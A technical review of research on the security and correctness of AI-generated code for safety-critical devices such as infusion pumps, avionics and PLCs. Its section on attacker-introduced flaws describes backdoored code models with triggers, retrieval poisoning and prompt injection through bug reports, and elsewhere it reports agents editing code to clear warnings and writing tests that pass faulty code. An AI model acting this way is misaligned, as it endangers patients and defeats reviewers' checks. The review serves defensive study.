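Security instructions in the prompt sometimes changed what the program did. In a sample of 15 tasks, GPT-4o removed or replaced something the task explicitly required in three when given the plainest detailed prompt, and in nine or ten when given the security prompts. The required items were unsafe, and the replacements were often safer. In a certified project, however, the code would no longer match its requirement, and a reviewer would have to notice the change without being told about it.

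Asking a model to predict the risks before it writes the code has had less effect. *Guiding AI to Fix Its Own Flaws* (Yan, Vaidya and colleagues, 2025) reports an average improvement of 1.9% across models and 12.4% for GPT-4o. The most useful predictions named the weakness, explained how it could arise in the task and specified how to avoid it, which is roughly what a security engineer would put in a requirement.

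#### Firmware and chip designs

HardSecBench, a test set by Chen and colleagues, is closer to embedded work. Of its 924 tasks, 325 ask for firmware in C and 599 for chip designs in Verilog, a language for describing circuits. The researchers gave the model each task's functional requirements but withheld its security requirements, then tested the code against both. They scored the first version that compiled, and in a separate trial gave the model feedback on its functional mistakes before testing security.

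| Model | Functional tests passed, first attempt | Security tests passed, first attempt | Functional tests passed, after feedback | Security tests passed, after feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 93.9% | 42.5% | 97.7% | 46.1% |
| GPT-5.1 | 91.7% | 40.0% | 97.3% | 45.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 91.7% | 37.5% | 97.1% | 42.9% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 85.3% | 32.1% | 97.0% | 42.4% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 73.7% | 28.1% | 95.9% | 39.6% |

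Feedback removed most of the functional failures but left more than half of the security tests failing. A coding agent that runs a project's tests and fixes whatever fails would have the same limitation if those tests checked only functionality. Giving a model five attempts did not help much, because the attempts tended to share the same weaknesses.

General reminders about security improved the results of several commercial models, and naming the type of weakness improved them further. Smaller downloadable models barely improved with these hints, which suggests that they lack the security knowledge or cannot apply it. Without hints, a model's general coding ability poorly predicted its security score.

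Gemini 3 Pro generated HardSecBench's tasks, reference solutions and tests, although experts checked a sample of 100 tasks. On average, the tests caught about 70% of the errors that the researchers planted, so some insecure code may have passed. The security scores also measure only the protections that the models add unprompted. They might be closer to the functional scores if the requirements specified every protection, but HardSecBench does not test that.

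#### What newer models change

De Moura and colleagues compared three releases from each of seven model families, the latest from August 2026. They ran 380,800 programs, testing each on ordinary inputs and on an input meant to trigger a weakness. In every family, the newest release wrote more code that passed both tests than the first release did. However, every family still produced some programs that worked but failed the security test. When the models had a single attempt, these made up 13% of the programs from GPT-5.6 Sol and 28% of those from Gemini 3.1 Pro.

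These figures look far better than those from Xu and colleagues, who judged 10.6% of GPT-5.6 Sol's C++ programs safe when the prompt did not mention security. De Moura and colleagues also left security out of their prompts, but their tasks describe the intended behaviour and do not demand unsafe code. Rates from different studies are therefore not comparable, even for the same model.

Switching to a newer model can also bring back old flaws. Code from OpenAI's earlier GPT-4o had no out-of-bounds reads in the relevant tasks, but code from OpenAI's newest models had some. Among the newest models, Gemini 3.1 Pro produced code with the highest rate of integer overflow, although its predecessor's code had almost none. A company that changes models during a long project should therefore repeat its security checks, even if the new model is better overall.

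C had the highest rate of insecure code among the five languages for 27 of the 32 models. However, every model had its lowest rate on a separate group of C tasks about memory safety. This is somewhat encouraging for embedded programming, but each of those tasks was a single function, and memory errors in real devices often involve several functions written with different assumptions about the same data.

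#### How the results apply to certified software

People also write insecure code, but few of these studies compare it with generated code. *LLMs + Security = Trouble* (Livshits, 2026) describes a comparison by Chong and colleagues, who found that GPT-4o's C solutions to programming puzzles contained 11.2% more security problems than human solutions, and its implementations of standard algorithms 7.1% more. Missing bounds checks and overflow protection were frequent causes. Morkonda and colleagues cite other research in which models performed about as well as human developers. They also cite an experiment with C programmers in which using an assistant made no significant difference. Another experiment found that people with an assistant wrote less secure code and were more confident in it. The evidence does not show a large, consistent difference between generated and human code.

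None of the vulnerability-rate studies tested code from a certified project. Most of the tasks involve writing a short piece of code, often in Python for a website, and many of the weaknesses concern web pages and databases. Those weaknesses would matter on a hospital server that sends drug libraries to pumps, but much less in a flight control computer. Developers on a certified project would also give the model detailed requirements and coding rules, and people would review and test the result. The published rates are for code produced without these steps. They are good evidence that models omit protections nobody requested, but they can't be used to predict how many flaws would reach a finished aircraft or device.

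### Flaws an attacker can introduce

An accidental flaw may stay harmless for years because nobody has found it. Livshits warns that tools for finding flaws are improving quickly, so code that withstands today's tools may not withstand next year's. This is a particular concern for aircraft and reactors, which often stay in service for decades. Language models and coding agents also give attackers new ways to introduce flaws deliberately.

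#### Invented packages

Programmers often build on packages, which are ready-made pieces of code downloaded from a public collection. Language models sometimes recommend packages that do not exist. Jha and colleagues cite research by Spracklen and colleagues in which, on average, at least 5.2% of the packages recommended by commercial models and at least 21.7% of those recommended by open-source models did not exist. The models, which are now about two years old, produced more than 200,000 different made-up names. Many of these names came up repeatedly, so an attacker could publish harmful code under one of them and wait for someone to install it. An engineer might notice that the package is new and unknown, but an agent with permission to install software could install it before anyone checked.

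C programs for embedded devices rarely download packages in this way, so the direct risk to the product is fairly low. But the scripts that build and test those programs are often written in Python, which relies on public packages. A harmful package could therefore steal source code or falsify test results without becoming part of the device.

#### Poisoned data and altered models

A model may already be compromised when a company first uses it. An attacker could place misleading examples in its training data, or alter a downloadable model and publish the new version. The model might then write insecure code only under certain conditions and perform normally otherwise. Jha and colleagues describe experiments in which something as ordinary as a programmer's indentation style could trigger the insecure code. Trying the model on sample tasks would probably not reveal the compromise.

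In other experiments, researchers hid the harmful examples from tools that screen training data. Someone who suspects a problem has no practical way to remove it without damaging the model's general coding ability. Most of these studies tested single pieces of code, so they provide less evidence about agents that test and revise their work.

Attackers may also target the manuals and existing code that many coding assistants search before answering. Jha and colleagues cite an experiment in which five planted texts per question nearly always controlled the answer, even in a collection of millions. A plausible example with a subtle weakness may be enough, even if it contains no instructions to the model. An engineer who later finds the flaw will probably take it for an ordinary mistake.

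#### Hostile text read by a coding agent

A coding agent reads bug reports, comments, manuals and error messages as it works. The model receives them as text alongside the engineer's instructions, and nothing reliably separates them from the instructions. Someone who can add text to one of these sources may be able to redirect the agent. This attack is called prompt injection. For example, if a pump maker lets an agent read customers' bug reports and edit the code, a malicious report might cause the agent to weaken a check while appearing to fix the reported problem.

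The damage an agent can do depends on its permissions. If it can edit only one file, the harm is limited and a reviewer can examine the change. If it can alter the build system, it might disable a check that engineers later cite as evidence. Jha and colleagues also describe risks from extensions, which connect agents to outside tools. An extension can change after approval, or report that an action succeeded when it did something else.

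Filters that look for hostile instructions are unreliable in software projects, because legitimate files also contain instructions, such as how to install a program. Restricting what the agent can do is more dependable, since it limits the damage even if nobody recognises the attack, but researchers have tested this approach mainly on general office-style tasks and much less on code projects.

#### Leaks of design data

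Engineers usually access the strongest commercial models through an outside service, so they have to send it their code. For a reactor or aircraft supplier, this could include control logic, network layouts and alarm limits, and export or cybersecurity law may restrict where such data can go. Even a short request for help with a known weakness reveals to the service that the weakness exists and where to find it.

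Jha and colleagues describe several ways other people might obtain this material. A model can memorise code from its training data and repeat it. Commercial coding tools have exposed thousands of passwords and keys from training code, including at least two that still worked. An audit found that seven providers shared stored prompt data between customers to reduce computation, which can reveal information about what others have sent. Agents can also expose secrets, for instance by copying a password into a log. A supplier can ask a service not to train on its code, but usually has little means of checking whether the service complies.

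### What isolation and a fixed component list can prevent

Some companies develop sensitive software on networks with no internet connection. Certified projects also normally control the exact version of each component they use. These precautions, which predate language models, remove some of the new risks but do little to reduce others.

| Risk | Effect of an isolated network | Effect of a fixed component list | What remains |
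|---|---|---|---|
| Accidental weaknesses | None while the code is being written | None | The whole risk |
| Invented packages | Blocks direct downloads | Blocks packages that are not on the list | Harmful packages that someone approves by mistake |
| Poisoned or altered models | Stops the model from contacting outsiders | Can show that the model file is the approved one | Harmful behaviour already in the approved model |
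| Hostile text | Blocks live web pages and makes theft harder | Stops listed components from changing unnoticed | Text in supplier files, bug reports and approved components |
| Leaks to outside services | Prevents them if the model runs inside the network | None | Leaks between teams or through removable storage |

A component list works only if the agent cannot add to it without approval. Whoever approves an addition needs to check more than a database of known vulnerabilities, because a newly published harmful package may not have been reported yet. Jha and colleagues suggest also considering the package's age, origin and reputation.

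Neither precaution can show that a model was trustworthy when it was approved. A digital fingerprint can confirm that a company has the same file it approved last year, but that file may already have been compromised. Hostile text can also enter an isolated network whenever someone imports a supplier's manual or source code. An agent that reads this text could damage the project even though it could not send anything out of the network.

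Isolation also limits the choice of models, since the company needs one it can run on its own computers. De Moura and colleagues found no general security penalty for downloadable models compared with commercial ones, but their largest machine had eight processors with about 1.1 terabytes of memory in total. Smaller models are cheaper to run, but in eight of the nine cases where they found a clear difference between the large and small versions of a model, the small one was less secure.

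Very small models can do much worse. Sriram, Pradhan and Saha (2026), in *Tool-Guided Retrieval-Augmented Repair for Securing LLM-Generated C Code*, tested several on 5,000 C tasks involving weaknesses relevant to embedded devices. CodeLlama 7B, an older model that runs on modest hardware, had a security defect rate of 49%, which analysis tools and repeated repairs reduced to 19%. A company that isolates its network but does not buy enough hardware to run a strong model may therefore keep its designs private but get more accidental flaws in its code.

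## Wrong behaviour and broken coding rules in generated control software

A program can be free of every weakness in the CWE catalogue and still be dangerous. The catalogue mostly describes code that would be wrong in almost any program, such as a write past the end of a buffer. It does not specify the correct dose of a drug or the order in which a particular machine must move. A drug pump with no security flaws could still deliver ten times the intended dose without being attacked.

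### The choices behind a one-sentence requirement

Suppose an engineer gives a model the requirement "The pump shall not deliver more than the maximum dose set for the drug." A nurse would probably understand this, but it leaves out several details that the code must specify, and a model will usually choose them without comment.

Generated code for an infusion pump could confuse units. The drug library might store the maximum dose in milligrams while the pump measures what it delivers in millilitres. If the drug contains 10 milligrams per millilitre, code that compares the two numbers directly would treat a limit of 20 milligrams as 20 millilitres and allow 200 milligrams.

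The sentence also doesn't give a range for the limit or specify the period it covers. A maximum per hour could apply to any 60-minute period or to each hour on the clock. If it applies to each clock hour, the pump could deliver a full hour's maximum just before ten o'clock and another just after. A stored limit of zero could mean either "give none" or "nobody has set a limit".

An infusion pump's flow sensor might stop responding. If the code counts missing readings as zero, the running total of the dose stops rising and never reaches the limit. If the code stops the pump instead, it could kill a patient whose blood pressure depends on the drug. The code also needs a timeout, which is how long it waits for a reading before it reacts. At 5 milligrams a minute, a 30-second timeout lets through 2.5 milligrams unmeasured, while a very short one would cause false alarms that staff learn to ignore.

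Finally, the pump restarts when someone changes the battery. If the running total resets to zero, the patient could receive a second full dose. If the pump saves the total, it needs a way to detect when a nurse has connected it to a different patient.

The answers on units, range, sensor loss, timeout and restart are all derived requirements, because none comes directly from the original sentence. An engineer could write one down as "if no valid flow reading arrives for two seconds, the pump shall stop and sound an alarm". A doctor could then object that stopping is wrong for some drugs. If the behaviour exists only in code, the people who could spot the problem may never see it.

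DO-178C therefore requires developers to give derived requirements to the people responsible for the whole system, including those who assess its safety, as Jama Software's *AI-Generated Code Risks* explains. According to the FAA's *DO-178B/C Differences Tool* (2014), a guide for the agency's engineers, DO-178C has more feedback paths between system and software work than the previous version. This feedback matters because a safety assessment depends on assumptions about what the software will do. If the assessors assumed that a sensor failure would trigger an alarm, but the code treats the failure as zero flow, their conclusion is wrong. DO-178C does not cover pumps, but the FDA's suggested link from every hazardous situation to a control has the same weakness, because nobody can assess behaviour they don't know about.

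Jama, which sells requirements management software, says a model makes dozens of these decisions for each feature and records none of them. It gives no measurements to support this, and people also leave choices unrecorded. In a study for the FAA, Boeing researchers DeSalvo and Fogarty (2016) examined eight real cases and questioned experts about requirements problems in avionics. Their report, *Safety Issues and Shortcomings With Requirements Definition, Validation, and Verification Processes*, lists incomplete, incorrect or missing requirements as one of four major root causes. The problem is therefore older than language models, but models can produce much more code before anyone asks a question.

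### What MISRA rules forbid

Some unstated choices concern the programming language rather than the patient. Many constructs in C and C++ compile without errors or warnings but behave in ways the programmer did not expect. If a C program stores 300 in a variable that holds only 0 to 255, the variable will contain 44. If it stores −1, the result is 255.

MISRA, originally the Motor Industry Software Reliability Association, publishes rules that forbid such silent conversions and many other risky constructs. The rules also ban code that has no effect and require programmers to mark values that should stay constant, so that nothing can change them by accident. Another rule is that a function should have only one exit, because an early exit can skip a final step such as closing a valve. DO-178C requires developers to define a coding standard and follow it, and MISRA is a common choice, though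 not a required one.

Under MISRA C:2012, developers may never break mandatory rules, may break required rules if they document and justify the deviation, and should normally follow advisory rules.

Umer tested generated code against the C++ rules in 2025, using free online versions of ChatGPT, DeepSeek, Gemini, Meta AI and Microsoft Copilot. Each wrote one program to calculate checksums, which are numbers sent with a message so that the receiver can detect corruption. The prompt specified 100% compliance, but PC-lint Plus, a static analysis tool, found between 13 and 67 violations in each program of 52 to 69 lines. DeepSeek's program had the fewest violations, but it did not compile. Of the 155 violations in total, 44 were implicit conversions between number types that allow negative values and types that don't.

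These totals can make code look worse than it is. Of the 18 violations in ChatGPT's program, 12 came from a single line of test data. Only one violation of a required rule was in the checksum calculation itself, and ChatGPT fixed it when Umer pointed it out. The models, which include GPT-4o, are now well out of date, and one program from each is not enough to rank them.

*Comparative Analysis of the Commonly Used Code Generated by Large Language Models* (Öztop, 2026), a student project at Middle East Technical University (METU) in Turkey, used newer models and also checked whether the code worked. In December 2025, Öztop gave six tools two tasks and collected three programs per task from each. The first task was CRC16, a checksum that needs only simple bit operations. The second was COBS, which rewrites a message to contain no zero bytes so that a zero can mark the end of each packet. COBS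 requires careful buffer handling. Both prompts specified the algorithm in some detail and required full compliance with MISRA C.

| Tool | CRC16: average violations | COBS: average violations | COBS: programs that worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 2.3 | 1.0 | 1 of 3 |
| Gemini | 0.3 | 3.0 | 3 of 3, one after a correction |
| ChatGPT | 1.0 | 5.3 | 3 of 3 |
| DeepSeek | 1.3 | 9.7 | 2 of 3 |
| GitHub Copilot | 2.0 | 9.7 | 2 of 3 |
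| Microsoft Copilot | 0.7 | 15.3 | 2 of 3 |

All the CRC16 programs worked, although GitHub Copilot needed corrections for two of its three. On COBS, Claude had the fewest violations but was also the least reliable. Two of its three programs failed because they added extra zeros, so a nearly clean report from a rule checker was no evidence that the code worked. Öztop suggests that Claude may follow coding standards at the expense of the algorithm, but three programs are too few to establish that. The prompt also mentioned a packet marker without specifying whether the encoder should add it, and a zero at the end could be that marker. Some of the failures may therefore come from another unstated choice.

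The violation counts are also a poor measure of danger. No program broke a mandatory rule, and 68 of the 132 violations in the COBS programs were of the advisory rule that a function should have a single exit. Models probably break it so often because most published C code returns early when it detects an error. Öztop considered only three violations critical, all of them calculations that could produce an invalid memory address. They occurred in decoders that ChatGPT and Microsoft Copilot had added without being asked. In a certified project, a traceability check should flag such unrequested code.

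### A reactor shutdown algorithm and a cruise control

A model has probably seen the published definition of a checksum many times, but a plant's control logic often has no published definition. In *An Empirical Study of the Code Generation of Safety-Critical Software Using LLMs*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2024) had a GPT-based model write a reactor shutdown algorithm and a car's cruise control. The results are too old to measure what current models can do, but they show in detail what a model leaves out.

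In the shutdown algorithm, a comparator checks each measurement against a limit. It switches on and off at different levels (hysteresis), so a signal hovering near the limit does not make it switch repeatedly. A voter combines four redundant channels and adjusts when a "quality bit" marks a channel's reading as bad. A latch holds a signal until something resets it.

Liu and colleagues first gave the model only the overall requirements. The model left out the comparator's function, only partly implemented the latch and did not fully handle bad channels. With more specific requirements, it wrote a comparator without hysteresis, and the voter still did not fully handle bad channels. For the cruise control, the overall requirements did not specify how to control the throttle, so the model used its own method, which was incomplete.

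A third prompt listed the features that engineers in the field would expect and set rules for coding, structure, safety and performance. The researchers rated the resulting code 100% complete, compared with 80% for the prompt with specific requirements and 30% for the prompt with overall requirements. The code complied with an older version of MISRA C and passed tests with out-of-range and malicious inputs.

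These are the researchers' ratings of their own prompting method on two small examples. They also report that the work took one hour, compared with 24 hours using SCADE, a conventional code generator, but note that the model's code still needs comprehensive verification. The better prompt also shifts much of the thinking to the engineer, who has to recognise the need for hysteresis, which the model missed, and ask for it.

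### Programs for industrial controllers

There is more research on generated PLC programs, but researchers have defined "success" in very different ways. *LLM4PLC* (Fakih, Dharmaji and colleagues, 2024) used 40 test files and models such as GPT-4 and Code Llama, and the increase from 47% to 72% mentioned earlier is in the share of programs that compiled. By that measure, a program that opens the wrong valve would count as a success if it compiled.

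The researchers also assessed behaviour in other ways. Experts rated the correctness of GPT-4's code at 2.25 out of 10 without the system and 7.75 with it. The 72% often quoted beside this improvement is for Code Llama, whose correctness score reached only 6.5. The researchers also ran one program on a miniature factory, where it operated a model warehouse. This was a useful demonstration in 2024, but a success rate can't be estimated from one working program.

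PLC code is harder to test properly because a controller runs its program in a continuous loop, and the result can depend on what happened many passes earlier. In each pass, called a scan, the controller reads the sensors, calculates and updates its outputs. *Compilation Is Not Correctness* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026) introduces CycleBench, a test set that compares a generated program's outputs with those of a reference program after every scan. Its 301 tasks use Structured Text, a PLC language that resembles ordinary programming languages.

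One program from GPT-4o shows why tests should check the outputs after every scan. The task was to program a shift register, a row of four bits that move along one place when a signal arrives. The first bit takes a new value, and each of the others takes the old value of the bit before it. GPT-4o's program updated the first bit, then copied its new value into the other three. With the register at 1111 and a new value of 0, it produced 0000 instead of 0111. Two scans later, a reset set every bit to zero, and the outputs were correct again. The program would therefore have passed a test of only the final outputs. On a conveyor that used such a register to track faulty parts, the controller would have lost the records of three of them.

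Across eight models and four methods of generation, 84% of the programs compiled but only 72% behaved correctly. GPT-5.5 did best among the models that simply answered the request, with 97% of its programs compiling and 84% behaving correctly, compared with 84% and 73% for GPT-4o. The models passed 87% of tasks whose reference program had at most 20 lines, but only 49% of those with more than 80 lines, and real control programs are often much longer than that.

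Chen and colleagues also classified 157 programs from five models that ran but gave wrong outputs. The largest group, 43, updated an output incorrectly. Another 35 had errors in arithmetic or at the boundary of a range, and 25 had problems with timing or the order of steps. Others mishandled resets, stored values or starting conditions. Checking only the last scan would have missed 98 of the 157. Some of the shortest errors might have no effect on a slow valve, but the benchmark doesn't include a plant, so it can't show which ones.

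*PLCWorld* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) added a simulated plant. Its software feeds the control program's commands to virtual grippers, lifts and conveyors, whose changing positions determine the next sensor readings. In one example, a program closes a gripper, waits a fixed time and raises the lift. If the gripper is slow but still within its specified range, the lift rises without the part. The commands are in the right order, but the program never checks that the gripper is holding the part.

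The 100 tasks are divided into easy tasks, which involve one basic function, medium tasks, which involve several functions within a job, and hard tasks, which involve independent jobs that share equipment. Each model answered in a single turn, without running or revising its code. The table combines the results for motion control and material handling tasks, weighted by the number of test cases.

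| Model | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 84% | 84% | 25% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 97% | 83% | 14% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 80% | 69% | 19% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 81% | 72% | 3% |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 75% | 51% | 1% |
| GPT-4o | 9% | 1% | 0% |

The gap between GPT-4o and the newer models shows how quickly results have improved. Results also depend heavily on the test. GPT-4o passed 73% of CycleBench but only 9% of the easy cases in PLCWorld, perhaps partly because PLCWorld counts programs that break its format rules as failures.

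Kim and colleagues recorded safety violations, such as moving without a required interlock, separately, because a program can finish the job and still commit one. On hard motion tasks, GPT-5.5's programs broke a safety constraint in 65% of runs. The researchers have not compared their simulator with physical equipment, and a coding agent that could test its program in the simulator would probably do better. Still, every model did worst on tasks with shared equipment, which is common in real plants.

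Kim and colleagues adapted four published systems that generate and check PLC code, all using GPT-5.5, and found that adding checks to the generation process brought no consistent improvement. In one case, the program could not finish its task but passed every check the system had generated for it, because the checks contained the same mistake. The program waited for confirmation that a part had arrived before releasing it, but the part could not arrive until the program released it.

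*SemaPLC* (2026) describes an agent that checks its code against the specification, compiles it and runs it. If the code still fails when the agent reaches its limits, the system reports the task as incomplete. Chen and colleagues rebuilt this system with GPT-4o and tested it on the 301 tasks. It accepted 75 programs, of which 69 were correct, and did not accept another 69 correct ones. Losing correct programs to keep out wrong ones is a reasonable trade for critical software, although six wrong programs were still accepted.

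None of these PLC tests included OpenAI's GPT-6 models, so current scores are probably higher. The tests also used general industrial tasks, so they don't measure how well a model would write reactor protection software from the detailed requirements of such a project.

### Why a rare error matters more than the average

A success rate of 84% or even 98% is measured across many tasks. Someone responsible for one pump or reactor needs to know whether a particular program is correct, and whether the model would generate a correct program again for the same task.

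*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that are easy for people, arranged in groups of four close variants. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, but their average fell to 86% when a model had to be right consistently across repeated tries and variants. All five could answer every group at least some of the time, so they usually had the ability but did not apply it reliably.

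This test's questions cover subjects such as simple arithmetic, logic and perception rather than coding, and 73% of the wrong answers involved interpreting images. The 86% is therefore not an estimate of how consistently a model writes control software.

The coding studies contain some evidence of inconsistency. In Öztop's COBS task, five of the six tools produced both working and broken programs from the same prompt, counting the Gemini program that did not compile until it was corrected. In PLCWorld, GPT-5.5 succeeded in 93% of medium material-handling cases over three sets of programs, but 85% in the set that Kim and colleagues used to compare it with the checking systems.

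A single run can make two models look more alike than they are. *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem yet still report it as solved* (2026) describes a test with 25 solvable engineering problems, again not coding tasks. GPT-6-Astra solved all 25 in each of three runs, while there were only 16 that GPT-6-Sol solved all three times. Yet their scores on the first run were too close to tell the models apart with confidence. Astra's 75 correct answers would still be compatible with an error rate of up to about 4%, even if each answer were an independent trial.

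Inconsistency is a particular problem when engineers regenerate code. If they ask a model to rewrite an accepted function with one small addition, the new version may also handle a lost sensor differently. Reviewers may not think to check for that change because nobody asked for it, so the code can stop meeting an approved derived requirement.

Small error rates also add up across a project. If a model wrote 98% of functions correctly, a project with 200 functions would contain about four wrong ones. If the errors were independent, the chance that all 200 were right would be about 2%. Review and testing should find most of the errors, but any that remained would be in every unit the manufacturer sold.

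Even a rare fault can appear often once control software is running. A controller that completes 100 scans a second runs its program more than eight million times a day, so a fault that affects one scan in a million would occur about nine times a day. Reactor shutdown logic, by contrast, may run for years before the conditions that should trigger it occur, so a fault could stay hidden until the plant needs to shut down.

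## Checking generated code with analysis tools, tests and human review

Teams normally look for such faults before release by running analysis tools on the source code, testing the program and having a second person read the code. An analysis tool needs only the code. A test also needs an expected result, which should come from the requirement, and a reviewer needs to understand both the requirement and the code.

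### Static analysis

The simplest static analysers search source code for risky patterns, such as calls to functions that don't check lengths. Others follow values through the program and can report when it uses a number from a network message as a table index without checking it first. Analysers take little effort to run, cover code that no test exercises, and are well suited to checking coding rules such as MISRA's. But they don't check whether the code meets its requirements, so they would normally accept a pump program that compares milligrams with millilitres.

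An analyser can raise a false alarm about safe code or miss a real flaw. In *Persistent Human Feedback, LLMs, and Static Analyzers for Secure Code Generation*, Firouzi and Ghafari (2026) measured both kinds of error on 1,080 programs that GPT-4o had written, critiqued and revised. Each task targeted one weakness, and trained reviewers checked by hand whether the program contained it. They judged 61% of the programs secure. Semgrep, a pattern-based analyser, rated 60% secure, but it missed 46% of the vulnerable programs, and 48% of its alarms were false. The two totals were close because its misses and false alarms were nearly equal in number. CodeQL, which traces data through the code, had a lower share of false alarms (33%) but missed 66% of the vulnerable programs.

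The results of analysis tools also depend heavily on the kind of flaw. Lunghi, Djire and colleagues (2026), in *Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation*, ran Semgrep and Bandit on Python programs from three models. In one set of tasks, between 62% and 87% of each model's working programs failed a security test, and the tools flagged at most 5.6% of those failures. In another set, whose designers had picked tasks that tend to trigger alarms, the tools flagged at least 80% of the insecure programs. But they also flagged so many safe programs that an alarm was weak evidence that a program was insecure. Of the working programs from DeepSeek-V4.1-flash, 45.5% were insecure, compared with 47.6% of the ones the tools flagged.

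Integer overflow in C is particularly hard for analysers to find. Suppose a program on a 32-bit processor reserves memory for *n* readings of four bytes each. If *n* is 1,073,741,825, the total should be 4,294,967,300 bytes, but that number doesn't fit in 32 bits and wraps round to 4. The program reserves room for one reading and then tries to store more than a billion. The faulty line is an ordinary multiplication, so it is hard to distinguish from safe code by searching for patterns.

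Blain and Noiseux (2026), in *Broken by Default*, used a solver, a program that searches for values meeting a set of mathematical conditions, to find such inputs for generated code. Six widely used analysers together missed 88 of the 90 flaws that the solver confirmed. The comparison favours the solver-based tool because it includes only flaws that the tool had found, and Blain and Noiseux founded the company that makes the tool. The tool's overflow check let *n* take any value, but the overflow cannot happen if the surrounding code never allows more than 100 readings.

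A coding agent can run an analyser itself and revise the code until the warnings stop. Lunghi and colleagues found that this can break a program when a warning conflicts with the task. One set of tasks required a server to accept connections from other machines, which a Semgrep rule flags. The models removed the required setting in 79 of 83 cases, although they had been prompted to put the task first.

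Removing warnings also improved security less than the analysers' results suggested. On the tasks chosen to trigger warnings, giving the warnings to DeepSeek-V4.1-flash raised the share of its programs that worked and had no warnings from 10% to 57%. The share that worked and were secure, as judged by another language model, rose only from 52.5% to 64.4%. That share was almost as high, at 63.5%, when the model was asked to criticise and revise its own code without an analyser. A clean analyser report is therefore weaker evidence that code is secure when an agent has edited the code to get that result.

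### Running the program

*The Illusion of Safety* (Mahmud, Sikder and colleagues, 2026) compared 7,223 C++ programs from three downloadable models with 1,695 human solutions to the same programming-contest problems. The analyser Cppcheck flagged 34% to 46% of each model's programs and 45% of the human ones, so the two groups looked about equally safe. The researchers then ran the programs with sanitizers, which are checks that a compiler inserts to report a memory error or overflow as it happens. The sanitizers detected errors in 9.3% of the generated programs that compiled and 2.6% of the human ones.

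This gap matters less to a project that already rejects code that fails its tests, because only 14 of the 614 generated programs that the sanitizers flagged passed all functional tests. The models were also mid-sized and are now fairly old, and contest problems are very different from control software.

Sanitizers can report only errors that a test input triggers, while other tools miss different errors. In one program, a large input made a loop run more than two billion times, which overflowed a counter. The sanitizers caught this, but a model checker, a tool that considers every possible input, found nothing wrong because it examined only the first ten passes through each loop. Among the 4,962 programs that ran at least one test, the sanitizers flagged 657 and the model checker 1,280, but only 120 were flagged by both. This is partly because the model checker reached no verdict on 438 of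 the 657 programs the sanitizers flagged. Many of the model checker's findings relied on inputs that the contest rules excluded.

### What full coverage measures

For Level A aviation software, engineers use modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC) to judge whether they have tested enough. MC/DC requires tests to show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome on its own.

Suppose a pump stops when (A and B) or C is true. A means the line pressure is high, B means the pressure sensor reports no fault, and C means a nurse has pressed stop. Three conditions have eight possible combinations, but four tests are enough.

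| Test | A: pressure high | B: sensor healthy | C: stop pressed | Pump stops? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | True | True | False | Yes |
| 2 | False | True | False | No |
| 3 | True | False | False | No |
| 4 | True | False | True | Yes |

Tests 1 and 2 differ only in A but have different outcomes, so A has an independent effect. Tests 1 and 3 show the same for B, and tests 3 and 4 for C. The reduction in tests grows quickly with the number of conditions. A decision with ten conditions has 1,024 combinations, but 11 tests can be enough.

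These tests would catch the error if a programmer wrote "A or B" instead of "A and B". In test 2, the faulty program would stop the pump, but the requirement is to keep the pump running.

The tests would not reveal a missing requirement. In test 3, the pressure reading is high, the sensor reports a fault and the pump keeps running without an alarm. A doctor might consider this dangerous, but the program passes because it meets the requirement. The requirement may also have left out a condition, such as air in the line. MC/DC applies only to the conditions in the code, so the team could reach 100% coverage without ever testing for air.

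Test coverage is more useful for finding code that nobody requested, which language models sometimes add. If engineers derive their tests from the requirements, the tests probably won't run an extra function, and the coverage report will show it as unexecuted.

### When the same model writes the code and the tests

The "A or B" mistake is much harder to catch if a model writes the faulty code and then derives the tests from it. The model could choose four tests that achieve full MC/DC for "A or B or C" and take the expected results from the code, so all four would pass.

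Zhao, Zhou and Cohen (2026), in *Evaluating and Mitigating the Misguidance Effect of Buggy Code*, call a test misguided if it passes on faulty code but fails on the corrected version. They gave 11 models Java code with known bugs. One function should have treated two pieces of text as equal if they contained the same characters, even if they were stored in different forms. Instead, it returned "not equal" for "abc" stored in two forms, and a model that read the code wrote a test requiring that answer. Anyone who later fixed the function would see the test fail and might conclude that the fix was wrong.

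Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026), in *On the risk of coding before testing*, found that models write less effective tests when they already have the code. They collected faulty Python programs written by models and asked five models to test them. The tests caught about 14% of the faults when a model wrote them in the same conversation as the code, as a coding agent often would, compared with about 25% when it started afresh with only the task description. Once a model had the code, adding the task description or asking it to reason step by step barely helped.

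Both rates are low partly because the researchers left out easy faults and used mostly small models. The difference between the rates is more informative. A coverage report would not have revealed it, since the tests executed more than 95% of the lines on average in both cases. *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate* (2026) similarly warns that coverage of faulty code may be a poor indicator of whether the tests will detect the fault.

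A simple precaution is to have the model write tests from the approved requirement in a separate session, without access to the code. This fits DO-178C, which already bases tests on requirements. Zhao and colleagues tried a version for projects without good requirements. A model first describes what the code was probably meant to do, then writes tests from that description alone. This produced fewer misguided tests and found more bugs. But the description can present a fault in the code as intended behavior, and even with an approved requirement, the same model may misread it both when writing the code and when writing the tests.

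In *LLM vs. Human Unit Tests* (2026), model-generated tests caught 69% of 29 real Python bugs, compared with 17.2% for human-written tests. However, the models received relevant project material, while the human tests were general-purpose. Collections of historical bugs also tend to leave out those that human tests caught early. The result is good evidence that generated tests can supplement human ones, but weaker evidence that they can replace them.

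### Human review

A human reviewer can question whether a requirement makes sense, which analysers and coverage tools cannot do. Good review takes time and some suspicion, and reviewers may lack both when the code looks polished and arrives quickly.

The best-known evidence of overconfidence is a 2023 experiment by Perry and colleagues at Stanford. According to Blain and Noiseux's summary, people with an AI assistant wrote less secure code but were more confident in it. The assistant was much weaker than current ones, so the difference in security may have changed. The overconfidence could persist even if models improve, because people who believe code is secure have less reason to read it closely. The experiment did not test independent reviewers.

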